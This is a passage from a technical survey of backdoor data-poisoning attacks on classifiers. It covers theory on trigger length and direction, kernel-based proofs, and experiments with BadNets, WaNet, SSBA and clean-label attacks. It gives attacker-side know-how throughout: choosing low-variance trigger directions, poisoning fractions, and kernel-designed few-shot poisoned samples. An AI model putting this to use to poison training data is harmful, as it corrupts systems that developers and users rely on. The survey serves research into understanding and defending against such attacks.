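Flynn and colleagues tested the prediction on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10, using about 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so d/n was about 0.32. With ρ = 0.05, they added the trigger to airplanes and relabelled them as automobiles. The trigger brightened a 2 by 2 patch in the top left corner across all three colour channels. They tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 and always tested at s = 0.5, which raises each of the patch's 12 numbers by about 14% of the full brightness range.

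In a logistic regression with λ = 0.0001, repeated with 25 random seeds, the success rate rose to a peak and then declined. Artificial Gaussian data with the same class means and covariance as the images gave results that closely matched both those on the real images and the numerical solution of the theory, so the images' non-Gaussian features seem to matter little for this linear model.

A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, showed the same rise and fall. It was trained 25 times at each training strength, with 50 passes through the data each time. This is evidence that the peak isn't limited to linear models, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same, because none of the theorems covers a network that learns its own features.

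A flexible model could also fail to respond to a weak test trigger for a different reason, if it classifies each input by comparing it with nearby training samples. Along a direction that the clean data does not use, clean samples have value 0 and poisoned samples have value r, so a triggered input with value s is closer to the poisoned samples only if s is more than r/2. Training with a trigger more than twice as long as the test trigger would then make the attack fail, even if the model recognised the full trigger perfectly. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the weakening influence of easy samples.

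### How the poisoning fraction changes the learned weight

An earlier analysis isolates the role of ρ. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, study ridge regression, which is linear regression with squared loss and a penalty on the weights. Their inputs are Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, and the clean labels have nothing to do with the inputs. A clean model can therefore only guess, and any ability to recognise the trigger comes from the poison. With fewer dimensions than samples and a vanishing penalty, the weight along the trigger is

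a = ρ r / (1 + ρ r²)

(The formula as printed has an extra factor of 2. That would push the average output for long triggers towards 2, although every poisoned sample has the label 1. Setting m = 0 in the later formula by Flynn and colleagues gives the version above.)

The weight a is largest at r = 1/√ρ. For ρ = 0.01, it is 0.04 at r = 5, peaks at 0.05 at r = 10, and falls to 0.04 at r = 20. Granziol and Flynn still report no decline in success as the trigger gets stronger, because they test with the same trigger used in training. The trigger's contribution to the output is then a r, which rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 across these three strengths.

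At any given r, more poison increases the weight on the trigger in this model. Flynn and colleagues show that when the classes have different means, more poison still raises the weight if r is small but lowers it if r is large. At large r, the weight is about (1 + b)/r, and extra poison reduces b by interfering with what the model learns about the clean classes. The attack does not get weaker, though, because a smaller b also means that inputs from class −1 start closer to the decision boundary. When r exceeds s, this more than makes up for the lower weight on the trigger.

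Granziol and Flynn also predict that for small ρ the success rate rises linearly from its starting value of 50%. This depends on the clean model's prediction being a guess. If the clean model is confident, the trigger first has to overcome the existing score, so the success rate may barely change with small amounts of poison and then rise sharply as more is added. Their own experiment with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 fits that pattern better than a straight line. At a learning rate of 0.01, poisoning 0.1% of the data gave a success rate of 2.38%, 0.3% gave 70.54% and 1% gave 90.22%. The learning rate also mattered, since at 0.03 poisoning 0.1% of the data already gave a success rate of 77.24%.

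Stronger regularisation reduces both the weight that the ridge model puts on the trigger and the random spread σ of the model's outputs. The attack's success rate depends on the ratio of that weight to σ, so a smaller weight does not necessarily lower it. For parameter values like those of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Granziol and Flynn find that stronger regularisation tends to help the attacker.

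### Distance from the clean data

A trigger's direction matters because a trigger of the same length can move an input far outside the clean data in one direction and barely outside it in another. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that for an effective attack, adding the poisoned data should barely change predictions on the original data, as long as the two sets are far apart. They based this hypothesis on kernel models, in which a training sample's influence depends on its distance from the input, and supported it with experiments on image networks. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, for example, a sample at distance 1 has a relative influence of 0.61, and one at distance 3 has only 0.01.

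Wang and colleagues, an overlapping group, later turned the idea into bounds on the model's errors. In their setting, the attacker selects each training sample with probability ρ, adds the vector r u to it and assigns it the target label, then adds the same vector to inputs at test time. Let E_clean, E_trig and E_mix be the poisoned model's expected errors on clean inputs, on triggered inputs and on the poisoned mixture it trained on, each measured as the distance from the ideal predictor for that kind of data. Let T be the probability that a clean sample lies more than r/4 from its class mean along u, for whichever class makes this more likely.

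For absolute error, the upper bounds are

E_clean ≤ (E_mix + T) / (1 − ρ)
E_trig ≤ (E_mix + T) / ρ

They hold if r is at least four times the distance between the class means, measured along u. For many learning methods, E_mix shrinks as the training set grows. T does not shrink with more data, because it comes from the overlap between clean and triggered inputs. Where the two kinds of input look alike, even the ideal predictor for the mixture must compromise between the true label and the target label.

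For a trigger of a given length, the bound on E_trig is tighter in a low-variance direction. With ρ = 0.05 and a Gaussian direction with standard deviation 1, a trigger of length 8 gives T = 0.046, which adds 0.91 to the bound. This makes the bound almost useless, since the error cannot exceed 1. A trigger of length 12 adds 0.05. In a direction with standard deviation 0.5, a trigger of length 8 adds only about 0.001.

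There are matching lower bounds. With positive constants K₁ and K₂ that depend on the clean data, they are

E_clean ≥ K₁ρG − K₂E_mix
E_trig ≥ K₁(1 − ρ)G − K₂E_mix

Here G is the lowest density of non-target samples in a small region one trigger length back from their class mean. Adding the trigger to samples in that region would move them to the middle of the class, where ordinary samples have a different label. If the region contains many samples, no learner can do well on both triggered and ordinary inputs.

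A small poisoned fraction ρ protects clean accuracy but weakens the guarantee for triggered inputs, and a large one does the reverse. The upper bound on E_trig contains a factor of 1/ρ, so it is loose when only one sample among thousands is poisoned. The one-sample theorem in Peinemann and colleagues covers that case for linear models by using a poisoned sample with a very large norm. Wang and colleagues leave open how quickly ρ can shrink as the training set grows.

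### The lowest-variance direction

For Gaussian data with variance in every direction, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given length points in the direction in which the clean data vary least, which is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalue. This direction minimises the errors on both clean and triggered inputs as the training set grows, for any fixed ρ between 0 and 1.

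They also find a threshold for the trigger's length in this direction. The attack succeeds, by their definition, if r² is above one constant times ln n, and fails if r² is below a smaller constant times ln n. The logarithm comes from the shape of the Gaussian tail. If V_u is the variance along u, T shrinks about as fast as exp(−r²/(32V_u)). If a clean model's error shrinks as n^(−γ), r² must be at least about 32γV_u ln n for T to shrink at least that fast.

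The required trigger length grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from a thousand samples to a million doubles ln n, which increases the required length by 41%. A trigger of fixed length that "fails" in this sense can still be useful to an attacker. It might work on 99% of inputs and still count as unsuccessful if, as the number of samples grows, the clean model's error goes to zero but the trigger's 1% failure rate doesn't.

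Clean samples never leave their class mean along an unused direction u, so T is zero for every positive r and there is no threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length eventually succeeds in such a direction. They suggest this explains why triggers that people cannot see can work, because images may occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, leaving many directions in which even a tiny change is distinctive.

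A short trigger can need many poisoned samples before it "eventually" works. In the linear example, suppose the attacker supplies k copies of the poisoned sample r u. The weight becomes min(C k r, 1/r), so the poisoned samples reach a score of 1 only if r is at least 1/√(Ck). With C = 1, a trigger of length 0.1 needs 100 copies. In Flynn and colleagues' notation, with a constant λ, the minimum length is √(λ/ρ), which doesn't shrink as n grows. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by considering learners whose error on the poisoned data shrinks in step with a clean model's error on clean data. A constant penalty on a linear model can prevent the error from shrinking this way.

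Flynn and colleagues derive the same preferred direction in a different way. For squared loss, the trigger's direction affects the learned weight only through g, and a larger g always means more weight. g is at most 1/(λ + τV_min), where V_min is the smallest variance, and it reaches this maximum when the trigger lies along the lowest-variance eigenvector. Weight on a high-variance direction makes the scores of clean inputs noisier, so the learner keeps it small, but weight on a low-variance direction adds little noise.

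In the synthetic setting used above, lowering the variance along the trigger from 1.8 to 0.2 raises the peak weight from 0.18 to 0.32 and moves the peak from r = 3.5 to r = 2.0. For very small r, the weight in the low-variance direction is 3.2 times the weight in the high-variance direction, but at r = 4 it is only 1.4 times as large. As r grows further, g cancels out of the ratio A/D and the direction stops affecting the weight. Choosing a low-variance direction therefore helps an attacker most when the training trigger must be small.

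The two papers agree that the lowest-variance direction is best for a trigger, but their models and reasons differ. Wang and colleagues allow a flexible learner and favour this direction because triggered inputs will rarely coincide with clean ones there. Flynn and colleagues study penalised linear models and favour it because the learner can place weight there with the least increase in loss. The penalty also limits the advantage in the linear case, since g can never exceed 1/λ, even in a direction with no variance.

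### Tests of length and direction

Wang and colleagues first tested their theory in two dimensions. They drew 100 training samples from two Gaussian classes with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They poisoned a fifth of the samples, using triggers of length 1, 3 or 5 at five angles. The learner used kernel smoothing, which predicts a label by averaging nearby training labels. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers reduced errors on both clean and triggered inputs, and vertical triggers gave the fewest errors on triggered inputs.

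The vertical axis had the lowest variance, but it was also perpendicular to the line joining the classes. A trigger along that line can move a sample into the other class, whatever the variance. The simulation therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from low variance and how much from avoiding the other class.

For images, they put a square in the lower right corner of 5% of the training pictures, 2 by 2 pixels for MNIST and 3 by 3 for CIFAR-10. They varied the square's pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255 and trained ResNet models:

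| Pixel value | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST: accuracy on triggered images | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy on triggered images | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The MNIST figures fit the theory well. The corners of these images are almost always black, so the pixel value directly measures how far the trigger moves the input. The figures also show the practical limit on the any-length theorem. At a pixel value of 1, the trigger lies in a nearly unused direction, but the network gave the target label to only 72% of triggered images and lost accuracy on clean ones.

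The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe the square as replacing the original pixels, not adding to them. A higher pixel value can therefore mean a shorter shift. If a pixel has a brightness of 120, replacing it with 1 changes it by 119, while replacing it with 30 changes it by only 90. Success rose with the pixel value, but it didn't necessarily rise with the length of the trigger.

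They also compared four image attacks on CIFAR-10: the BadNets patch, WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and two adaptive attacks, one with patches and one with blended patterns. For each input dimension, they divided the difference between clean and triggered data by the standard deviation. WaNet and the adaptive attacks made larger relative changes than BadNets in low-variance dimensions. This shows where those attacks change the image, but the comparison did not vary the trigger's direction alone. Dividing by a small standard deviation also makes any given change look larger. The adaptive attacks also use different triggers in training and at test time, a case the theorems do not cover.

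Flynn and colleagues ran a more direct test with ResNet-18. They selected 20 eigenvectors spanning the range of variances in the airplane and automobile images and used each as the trigger, with r = s = 0.5 and 25 runs per direction. The attack worked best along low-variance directions. Because length and poisoning fraction stayed the same, this is better evidence that direction matters in a deep network, though only for two classes from one dataset.

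### Gaussian data and fixed vectors

Wang and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on Gaussian data, and the general bounds do apply to other distributions whose density falls with distance from the class mean. But the ln n threshold depends on how the density falls. If the tail shrinks exponentially with distance r, as exp(−r/q) for some constant q, the necessary length grows with ln n rather than its square root. If the tail follows a power law, the length must grow as a power of n.

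The lowest-variance rule can fail too. For example, an input entry that is zero in 99.9% of clean samples and 10 in the rest has a variance of only about 0.1, but one sample in a thousand lies far from the mean. The probability that a Gaussian entry with twice that variance is more than 2.5 from its mean is about two in a hundred million. For a trigger of length 10, the Gaussian entry gives a much smaller T despite its higher variance. The general principle in Wang and colleagues is to choose the direction in which the clean density falls fastest, and variance identifies that direction reliably only when all directions have tails of the same shape.

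The assumption about clean data is less worrying for Flynn and colleagues' linear models because the Gaussian substitutes closely tracked the real images. But their theory assumes that the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, which rules out positive triggers.

Requiring the trigger to be a fixed vector is a stronger restriction, because many real triggers change different inputs in different ways. A pasted patch causes a shift that depends on the pixels it covers, and even an added patch has a different effect if some pixels are already at full brightness. Warping moves every image in a different direction. Wang and colleagues note that their inputs may be a network's internal features instead of raw pixels, and varied pixel changes might well produce a nearly constant shift in those features. But a network trained from scratch learns its features from the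 poisoned data, so the poison can alter the clean distribution and the trigger direction, which the theorems treat as fixed.

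## What is proved for neural networks

The linear proofs use the fact that adding s u to any input changes its score by s f·u. In a neural network, no single list of weights f makes this true for every input. For example, a tiny spam filter might have the score max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₂ counts the odd character and x₁ counts the word "lottery". One odd character raises the score of a message without "lottery" from 0 to 1, but a message with "lottery" three times stays at 0 until it contains four odd characters. A proof for networks therefore has to show that the trigger works on every input even though its effect varies between inputs.

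The ReLU function, max(0, t), is a common non-linear step in neural networks. Peinemann and colleagues extend their one-sample attack to networks that multiply the input by a weight matrix, apply the ReLU to each entry, repeat these two steps over several layers and finish with a weighted sum. These networks have no bias terms, the constants that most networks also add at each layer.

### The neural tangent kernel

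Training a network on one sample also changes its output on other inputs. After a small step of size η on a sample x′ with label y′, using squared loss, the output at x changes by about

η (y′ − f(x′)) K(x, x′)

Here K is the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. If both outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, K is large and training on x′ changes the output at x a lot.

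For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the input itself, so K(x, x′) is x·x′ and stays fixed during training. In a neural network, K depends on the current weights. But in a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that K stays almost constant, and the network trains like a linear model with fixed features. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and Peinemann and colleagues describe their results as particularly relevant to it.

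### How wide layers treat a random direction

The attacker uses the same randomly directed sample x_p = r u as in the linear case. At the input, this sample is almost perpendicular to every clean sample, and the proof has to account for how each layer transforms it.

The learner starts from random Gaussian weights. Training then changes each layer's matrix, and the theorem assumes that this change, applied to any vector, gives a result at most ε times as long. Peinemann and colleagues show that a wide enough layer of this kind alters lengths and angles in a predictable way. It roughly halves the squared length of every input, and two inputs at an angle θ come out with a cosine close to

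cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

Perpendicular inputs therefore have a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. Repeating the rule gives 0.49 after two layers, 0.60 after three and 0.74 after five. The poisoned sample stays distinguishable from the clean data, but it loses much of the near-perpendicularity that made a random direction useful in the linear case.

The necessary width is a constant times ω⁴/δ⁴. The tolerance δ limits the error in these rules, and ω, the Gaussian mean width, measures how far the data spread along a random direction. For data that fill a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, ω is about 56 and ω⁴ is about ten million. Real images fill much less of the space, so their ω is smaller, but δ = 0.1 still multiplies the width by 10,000. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that ω grows very little from one wide layer to the next, which lets them use the same rules at every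 layer.

### Fitting the poisoned sample

During training, the score of the poisoned sample changes at the rate

Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x_p, x_i)

where the sum includes every training sample, the poisoned one among them. The poisoned sample's own term contains K(x_p, x_p), which grows with r². The terms from clean samples grow only in proportion to r. A long enough poisoned sample therefore outweighs all the clean ones, and its score rises until it passes 1 − φ, where φ is a shortfall between 0 and 1. This is the same contest between r² and r as in the linear proof.

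A simplified version shows the size of the requirement. If we ignore the small errors and keep only the last hidden layer's part of the kernel, the condition is

r > nBτR/φ

where B now bounds the error on any clean sample during training and τ is the largest cosine between the poisoned sample and a clean one in that layer. With three hidden layers, τ is at least about 0.60. For a thousand clean samples, B = 1 and φ = ½, the poisoned sample must be about 1,200 times as long as the longest clean one, compared with 157 times for the linear classifier in 784 dimensions. The full condition includes the other layers and is stricter.

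(The printed proof has 1 − φ where this version has φ. While the sample scores below 1 − φ, its error is only guaranteed to exceed φ. The two agree at φ = ½, but for φ = 0.1 the corrected requirement is about nine times longer.)

The theorem assumes without proof that the weights stay close to their starting values and that the errors stay within B throughout training. It also treats training as a continuous process. With ordinary finite steps, a very long sample could make training unstable, because K(x_p, x_p) grows with r² and the safe step size shrinks as it grows.

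### The activation theorem

The theorem about test time is much simpler, and its proof does not use the width of the network at all. Suppose that

- the trained network gives the poisoned sample a score of at least 1 − φ, which is positive;
- within a distance γ of x_p, moving the input by a distance h changes the score by at most L h (L is a local Lipschitz bound);
- no clean input is longer than R.

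Then the patched input x + αx_p scores at least zero for every clean input x, as long as α is at least R/γ and at least LR/(1 − φ).

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network without biases scales with its input. For any positive α, max(0, αt) = α max(0, t), so each layer passes the factor α on to the next, and f(αz) = α f(z). Now factor α out of the patched input:

f(x + αx_p) = f(α(x_p + x/α)) = α f(x_p + x/α)

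The point x_p + x/α lies at a distance of at most R/α from x_p. Since α ≥ R/γ, this is no more than γ, so the Lipschitz bound applies:

α f(x_p + x/α) ≥ α (f(x_p) − L‖x‖/α) = α f(x_p) − L‖x‖ ≥ α(1 − φ) − LR

The last expression is at least zero because α ≥ LR/(1 − φ). That completes the proof.

For example, if R = 1, L = 3, γ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the two conditions become α ≥ 2 and α ≥ 3.33, so adding 3.33 copies of the poisoned sample satisfies both.

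Peinemann and colleagues assume the attacker knows L, though it is not obvious how an attacker who never sees the trained network would know it. The theorem's assumptions about the weights allow a crude estimate, since L can't exceed the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. For Gaussian starting weights in a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 neurons and one output, this product is about 146, plus an allowance for training. With R = 1 and φ = 0.1, the attacker would then need more than 160 copies.

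### Whether this is still a backdoor on the original input

Multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its score. The network therefore gives the patched input the same label as x_p + x/α, which is the poisoned sample with a faint copy of x added. As α grows, x matters less, so the attacker can succeed by making it irrelevant. In a linear model, x always contributes its full score f·x, and the patch has to outweigh it.

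The same algebra applies to a network trained without poison. If α is large enough, that network also gives every patched input the label it gives to x_p. For some random directions, this will be the target label by chance. Poisoning adds control over which label it is, so the comparison with a clean model matters especially at very high test strengths.

Manoj and Blum also require that a patch leave the true label unchanged. A person looking at a photograph of a dog under a pattern 160 times as strong would see only the pattern, and it's hard to call the result a picture of a dog. The theorem fits the formal definition of a patch function, but at such strengths the patch comes closer to replacing an image than to marking it.

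The proof does not hold when input values are limited. If a system clips pixel brightness to between 0 and 1, the network receives the clipped version of x + αx_p, which is no longer α times a point near x_p. For very large α, every pixel where x_p is positive becomes white and every pixel where it is negative becomes black, so all patched images become the same black-and-white pattern, whose cosine with x_p is only about 0.56. The attacker could use that pattern as the poisoned sample instead, but triggering the backdoor would then mean replacing the whole image with one from the training set. Rescaling a patched input to a normal length would not stop the attack, because rescaling does not change the sign of the score.

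Bias terms cause a different problem. They become negligible when the input has a very large norm, so far from the data a network with biases behaves like the same network without them. But training fitted the poisoned sample with the biases included, and the theorem gives no guarantee about that sample's score without them.

### Experiments with ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on three two-class tasks, with one poisoned sample each and ten random splits of the data:

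| Dataset | Task | Training samples | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digits | 1,000 | 512, 256, 64 |
| Covertype | odd- or even-numbered types of forest, from map data | about 50,000 | 512, 256, 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | vehicles or animals | 50,000 | 2048, 1024, 512, 256, 64 |

Training used squared loss and ran for 10 passes through the data on MNIST and 15 on the other datasets. Every patched test input received the attacker's label.

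On CIFAR-10, the poisoned sample had length at most R, the length of the longest clean image, and the patch had length about 4R, far less than the theorem requires for 50,000 samples. At this length, the original image still has some effect on the direction of the patched input, but that direction stays within 15 degrees of the poisoned sample. The patch would be very conspicuous in a picture, and the paper doesn't describe any clipping of pixel values.

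The layers in these networks are much narrower than the theory's width condition suggests. The experiments show that the attack works in ordinary small networks, but they can't confirm that it works for the reason given in the proof.

### Designing poisoned samples with the tangent kernel

If K really were constant, an attacker who knew the training data could calculate the effect of a poisoned sample exactly. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, use such a formula. Let e(x) be the part of the gradient at x that no combination of the clean samples' gradients can reproduce. Adding one poisoned sample x_p with label y_p then changes the prediction on a triggered input x_a by

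(e(x_p)·e(x_a) / ‖e(x_p)‖²) × (y_p − f(x_p))

where f(x_p) is the clean model's prediction. This is exact for regression with a fixed kernel and no penalty on the weights.

In a linear model with a trigger in an unused direction, e(x_p) is r u and e(x_a) is s u, provided that the clean data span the other directions. The fraction is then s/r, so a fixed test trigger has a larger effect when the training trigger is weaker. This fits the decline that Flynn and colleagues measured in ResNet-18 at high training strengths. The formula never rises with training strength because this learner has no penalty on large weights.

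In a network, the same trigger changes the gradient differently on different images. Hayase and Oh use a first-order approximation to argue that a small training trigger compensates for this mismatch, especially when the attacker can add only a few samples. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof by Peinemann and colleagues, which uses a very long poisoned sample, because the assumptions differ. Their attacker doesn't know the data and can use a trigger of any strength at test time, while Hayase and Oh assume a known dataset and a fixed test trigger.

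They tested the idea on pictures of trucks and deer from CIFAR-10, with faint vertical stripes as the trigger. They trained a large image network on clean data, computed its kernel, and adjusted the poisoned images to maximise the predicted success rate. The table compares these designed samples with ordinary ones, made by adding the test trigger to random truck pictures and labelling them "deer".

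| Poisoned samples | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed samples, kernel model | 85.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| Designed samples, real network | 11.0% | 35.2% | 72.1% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary samples, real network | 5.9% | 7.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% |

With no poison, the real network's rate was 5.5%, so the one designed sample that backdoored the kernel model barely affected the network. Thirty designed samples worked about as well as 300 ordinary ones.

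The choice of kernel mattered a great deal. With ten samples, the trained network's kernel gave the 72.1% in the table, while the kernel at random starting weights gave 11.3% and the kernel of an infinitely wide network gave 23.1%. The lazy regime assumes that the kernel doesn't change during training, so these results are direct evidence that the assumption described that network poorly.

Hayase and Oh also ask why one sample can have such a wide effect. In a small artificial dataset, they spread two classes along a line from −100 to 100 and placed one poisoned point in the middle. With the neural tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, the trigger could flip every test point in the other class. With a Laplace kernel, under which influence fades with distance, the trigger flipped only one point. They conjecture that tangent kernels give distant samples more influence, and support this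 with plots but not a proof.

### Networks that learn their features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies the training of a two-layer convolutional network outside the lazy regime. The network applies the same weights to every region of an image, and only its first layer is trained. Each artificial image has one region containing one of m useful features, while the other regions contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise region with a trigger vector of length r and changes the label.

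In this analysis, each of the m useful features appears in about n/m of the n training images, whereas all the poisoned images share the same trigger. If the features have length 1 and the trigger is perpendicular to all of them, the attack provably succeeds when ρr² is much larger than 1/m, where ρ is the fraction of images poisoned and r is the trigger's length. With 10,000 images and 100 features, this condition requires well over 100 poisoned images for a trigger of length 1, and well over 11 for one of length 3. The network then learns the trigger first and the useful features afterward. A companion theorem shows that the same network trained on clean data rarely responds to the trigger.

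The result holds with probability approaching 1 as the number of dimensions in each region grows, but it requires far more dimensions than real images have. For 1,000 training images, each region would need well over a million. The conditions also exclude attacks with one poisoned sample. They limit the trigger's length so tightly, relative to n/m, that the number of poisoned samples has to grow as the starting weights get smaller.

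The experiments use real images and ordinary BadNets patches. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones in the first five passes, as the race predicts. On MNIST, Li and Liu varied the training set size and the poisoning fraction. The lowest fraction they tried that gave a success rate above 95% was 4% for 4,000 images, 3% for 6,000, and 2% for 8,000 and 10,000. They take this as support for their condition, but these fractions amount to 160, 180, 160 and 200 images, which looks more like a fixed number than the fixed fraction in the theorem. With 2,000 training images, even 200 poisoned ones gave a success rate of only 69%.

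To isolate what learning a feature adds, Seddik and Seddik compare their linear classifier with a single neuron whose score also includes the term (β/2)(q·x)², where q is a direction and β a weight. If q points along the trigger, (q·x)² differs by about r² between poisoned and clean samples, so training gives it a weight of roughly ρr². Adding the trigger at test time then shifts the score by about this weight times r². The attack's success therefore depends on ρr⁴, whereas in the linear model it depends on ρr². An attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear model.

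The proof fixes q at its ideal direction and doesn't show that training finds it. When Seddik and Seddik trained q as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained some networks with frozen features and others with learned features on artificial data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning fraction, so results for the lazy regime may overstate how strong a trigger has to be in practice.

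*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) links relabelled poisoned samples near the boundary between classes to a rapid expansion of the region that the network assigns to the target label.

### Orthogonality and linearity

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), observe that networks often learn the backdoor before they learn the clean data. In their experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack had a 100% success rate after 10 passes through the data, when clean accuracy was only 71%. They therefore model training as two successive tasks, first the backdoor and then the clean data.

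The main theorem is that training on the second task leaves the backdoor intact if it moves the weights only in directions perpendicular to the gradients of the triggered samples' outputs. This follows directly in a network that responds linearly to small weight changes, because the change in each output is the dot product of its gradient and the weight change, which is zero. The theorem assumes this orthogonality and does not explain why it would occur. A second result relaxes the assumption and bounds the damage to the backdoor by the overlap between clean and triggered gradients.

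Whether real attacks are orthogonal is a matter of measurement. Zhang and colleagues computed the average gradient for 1,024 clean samples and for 1,024 triggered ones, and took the angle between them. They count about 70 degrees as nearly orthogonal. They also scored linearity by adding noise to the inputs of the neurons most active on triggered samples and checking how well a straight line predicted the change in their outputs, with 1 as a perfect fit. These are some of the results after 100 passes:

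| Model | Attack success rate | Angle | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 42° | 0.47 |
| BadNets | 100% | 79° | 0.99 |
| Blend | 100% | 73° | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 99% | 65° | 0.82 |
| Composite | 94% | 43° | 0.68 |

The Composite attack uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger. It worked 94% of the time with an angle close to the clean model's, so a successful backdoor doesn't have to be nearly orthogonal to the main task.

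The high linearity scores suggest why linear theory can be useful for deep networks. Once a trigger has switched on a set of ReLUs, making it somewhat stronger changes their outputs linearly. But the method of selecting neurons probably inflates the scores, since a ReLU with a large positive input is exactly linear under small noise, and the most active neurons are the most likely to have such inputs. Zhang and colleagues also state a proposition that some hyperplane captures the backdoor and persists through clean training. Its proof relies on these measurements, so the claim remains empirical.

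## Trigger designs tested on image classifiers

Attackers on image classifiers have tried many patch functions besides the fixed added vector that most of the proofs assume.

### Patches, blends, warps and sample-specific noise

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write two of the oldest designs as one formula:

patch(x) = (1 − m) x + m t

Here t is a trigger picture and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For the fixed patch in BadNets, m is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, so the square replaces the pixels beneath it. In the blended attack by Chen and colleagues, m has a low value such as 0.2, so the original picture stays visible under the trigger.

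The network learns to give the target label when it detects the square or the faint pattern, whatever else the image contains. Chen and colleagues also used a single picture as the trigger. Five poisoned samples among about 600,000 were enough to create this backdoor, but it works only on inputs that closely resemble that picture.

WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2021, adds no pattern. It bends the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet:

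patch(x)(p) = x(p + s h(p))

WaNet warps the image so that the colour at position p comes from a nearby position. The field h gives each point a small displacement that changes smoothly across the picture, and s sets the amount of distortion. The network has to learn the traces that the warp leaves in edges and textures. This seems to take a lot of poisoned data. *The Eminence in Shadow* lists 10% as the poisoning fraction at which WaNet exceeds 90% success. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats WaNet as the only one of its seven attacks that needs more than poisoned data, so WaNet only partly fits the data-poisoning threat model.

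Sample-specific noise changes an image x to x + η(x), where η produces a different perturbation for each image. In SSBA, a 2021 attack, a separate network hides a message in the image, and the victim model learns to detect the traces this leaves. The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* distinguished backdoors from adversarial examples by noting that the same backdoor trigger works on any input. Sample-specific noise has no fixed pattern, but the same function η generates it for every input.

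Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, compared several designs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 victim and relabelled poison. The percentages at the top are poisoning fractions, and those below them are attack success rates:

| Trigger | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.3–92.1% |
| Blended image | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% | 90.6–91.1% |
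| Sample-specific noise (SSBA) | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% | 91.1–91.2% |

The less conspicuous triggers need more poison, but these thresholds depend heavily on the trigger's size and opacity and on the training settings. *The Eminence in Shadow* reports that BadNets and blending need 7% poison to exceed 90% success, fourteen times the lowest fraction in this table.

### Correctly labelled poison

A clean-label attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This attack is difficult because the model can classify such images without using the trigger.

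A spam filter trained with hinge loss gives weight to an odd character planted by an attacker only if the message's ordinary words don't already score high enough for its label. Let b be the score from those words, and let r be the number of times the attacker adds the character to a message labelled "not spam". With the other weights held fixed, the character gets a weight of min(C r, (1 − b)/r) if b is below 1, and zero otherwise. With C = 1 and r = 2, a relabelled spam message with b = −1 produces a weight of 1, while a legitimate message with b = 1.5 produces none. If the attacker first rewrites the legitimate message to lower b to 0.2, the weight is 0.4.

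In 2019, Turner, Tsipras and Madry proposed the label-consistent attack, in which poisoned images keep their correct labels. Before adding the trigger, the attacker applies a small adversarial perturbation that makes the image hard for a network to classify. A person still sees a deer with the label "deer", but the network relies less on the deer and more on the trigger. Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class in this way, about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on a ResNet-34, with a clean accuracy of 93.1%.

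Other designs make the trigger easier to learn. *Narcissus* (2022) uses a stand-in model and examples from only the target class to optimise one pattern for all images. It changes at most 0.05% of the training data and reports success rates 30 to 64 times those of earlier clean-label attacks. The earlier attacks can therefore have succeeded at most about 3% of the time in that comparison.

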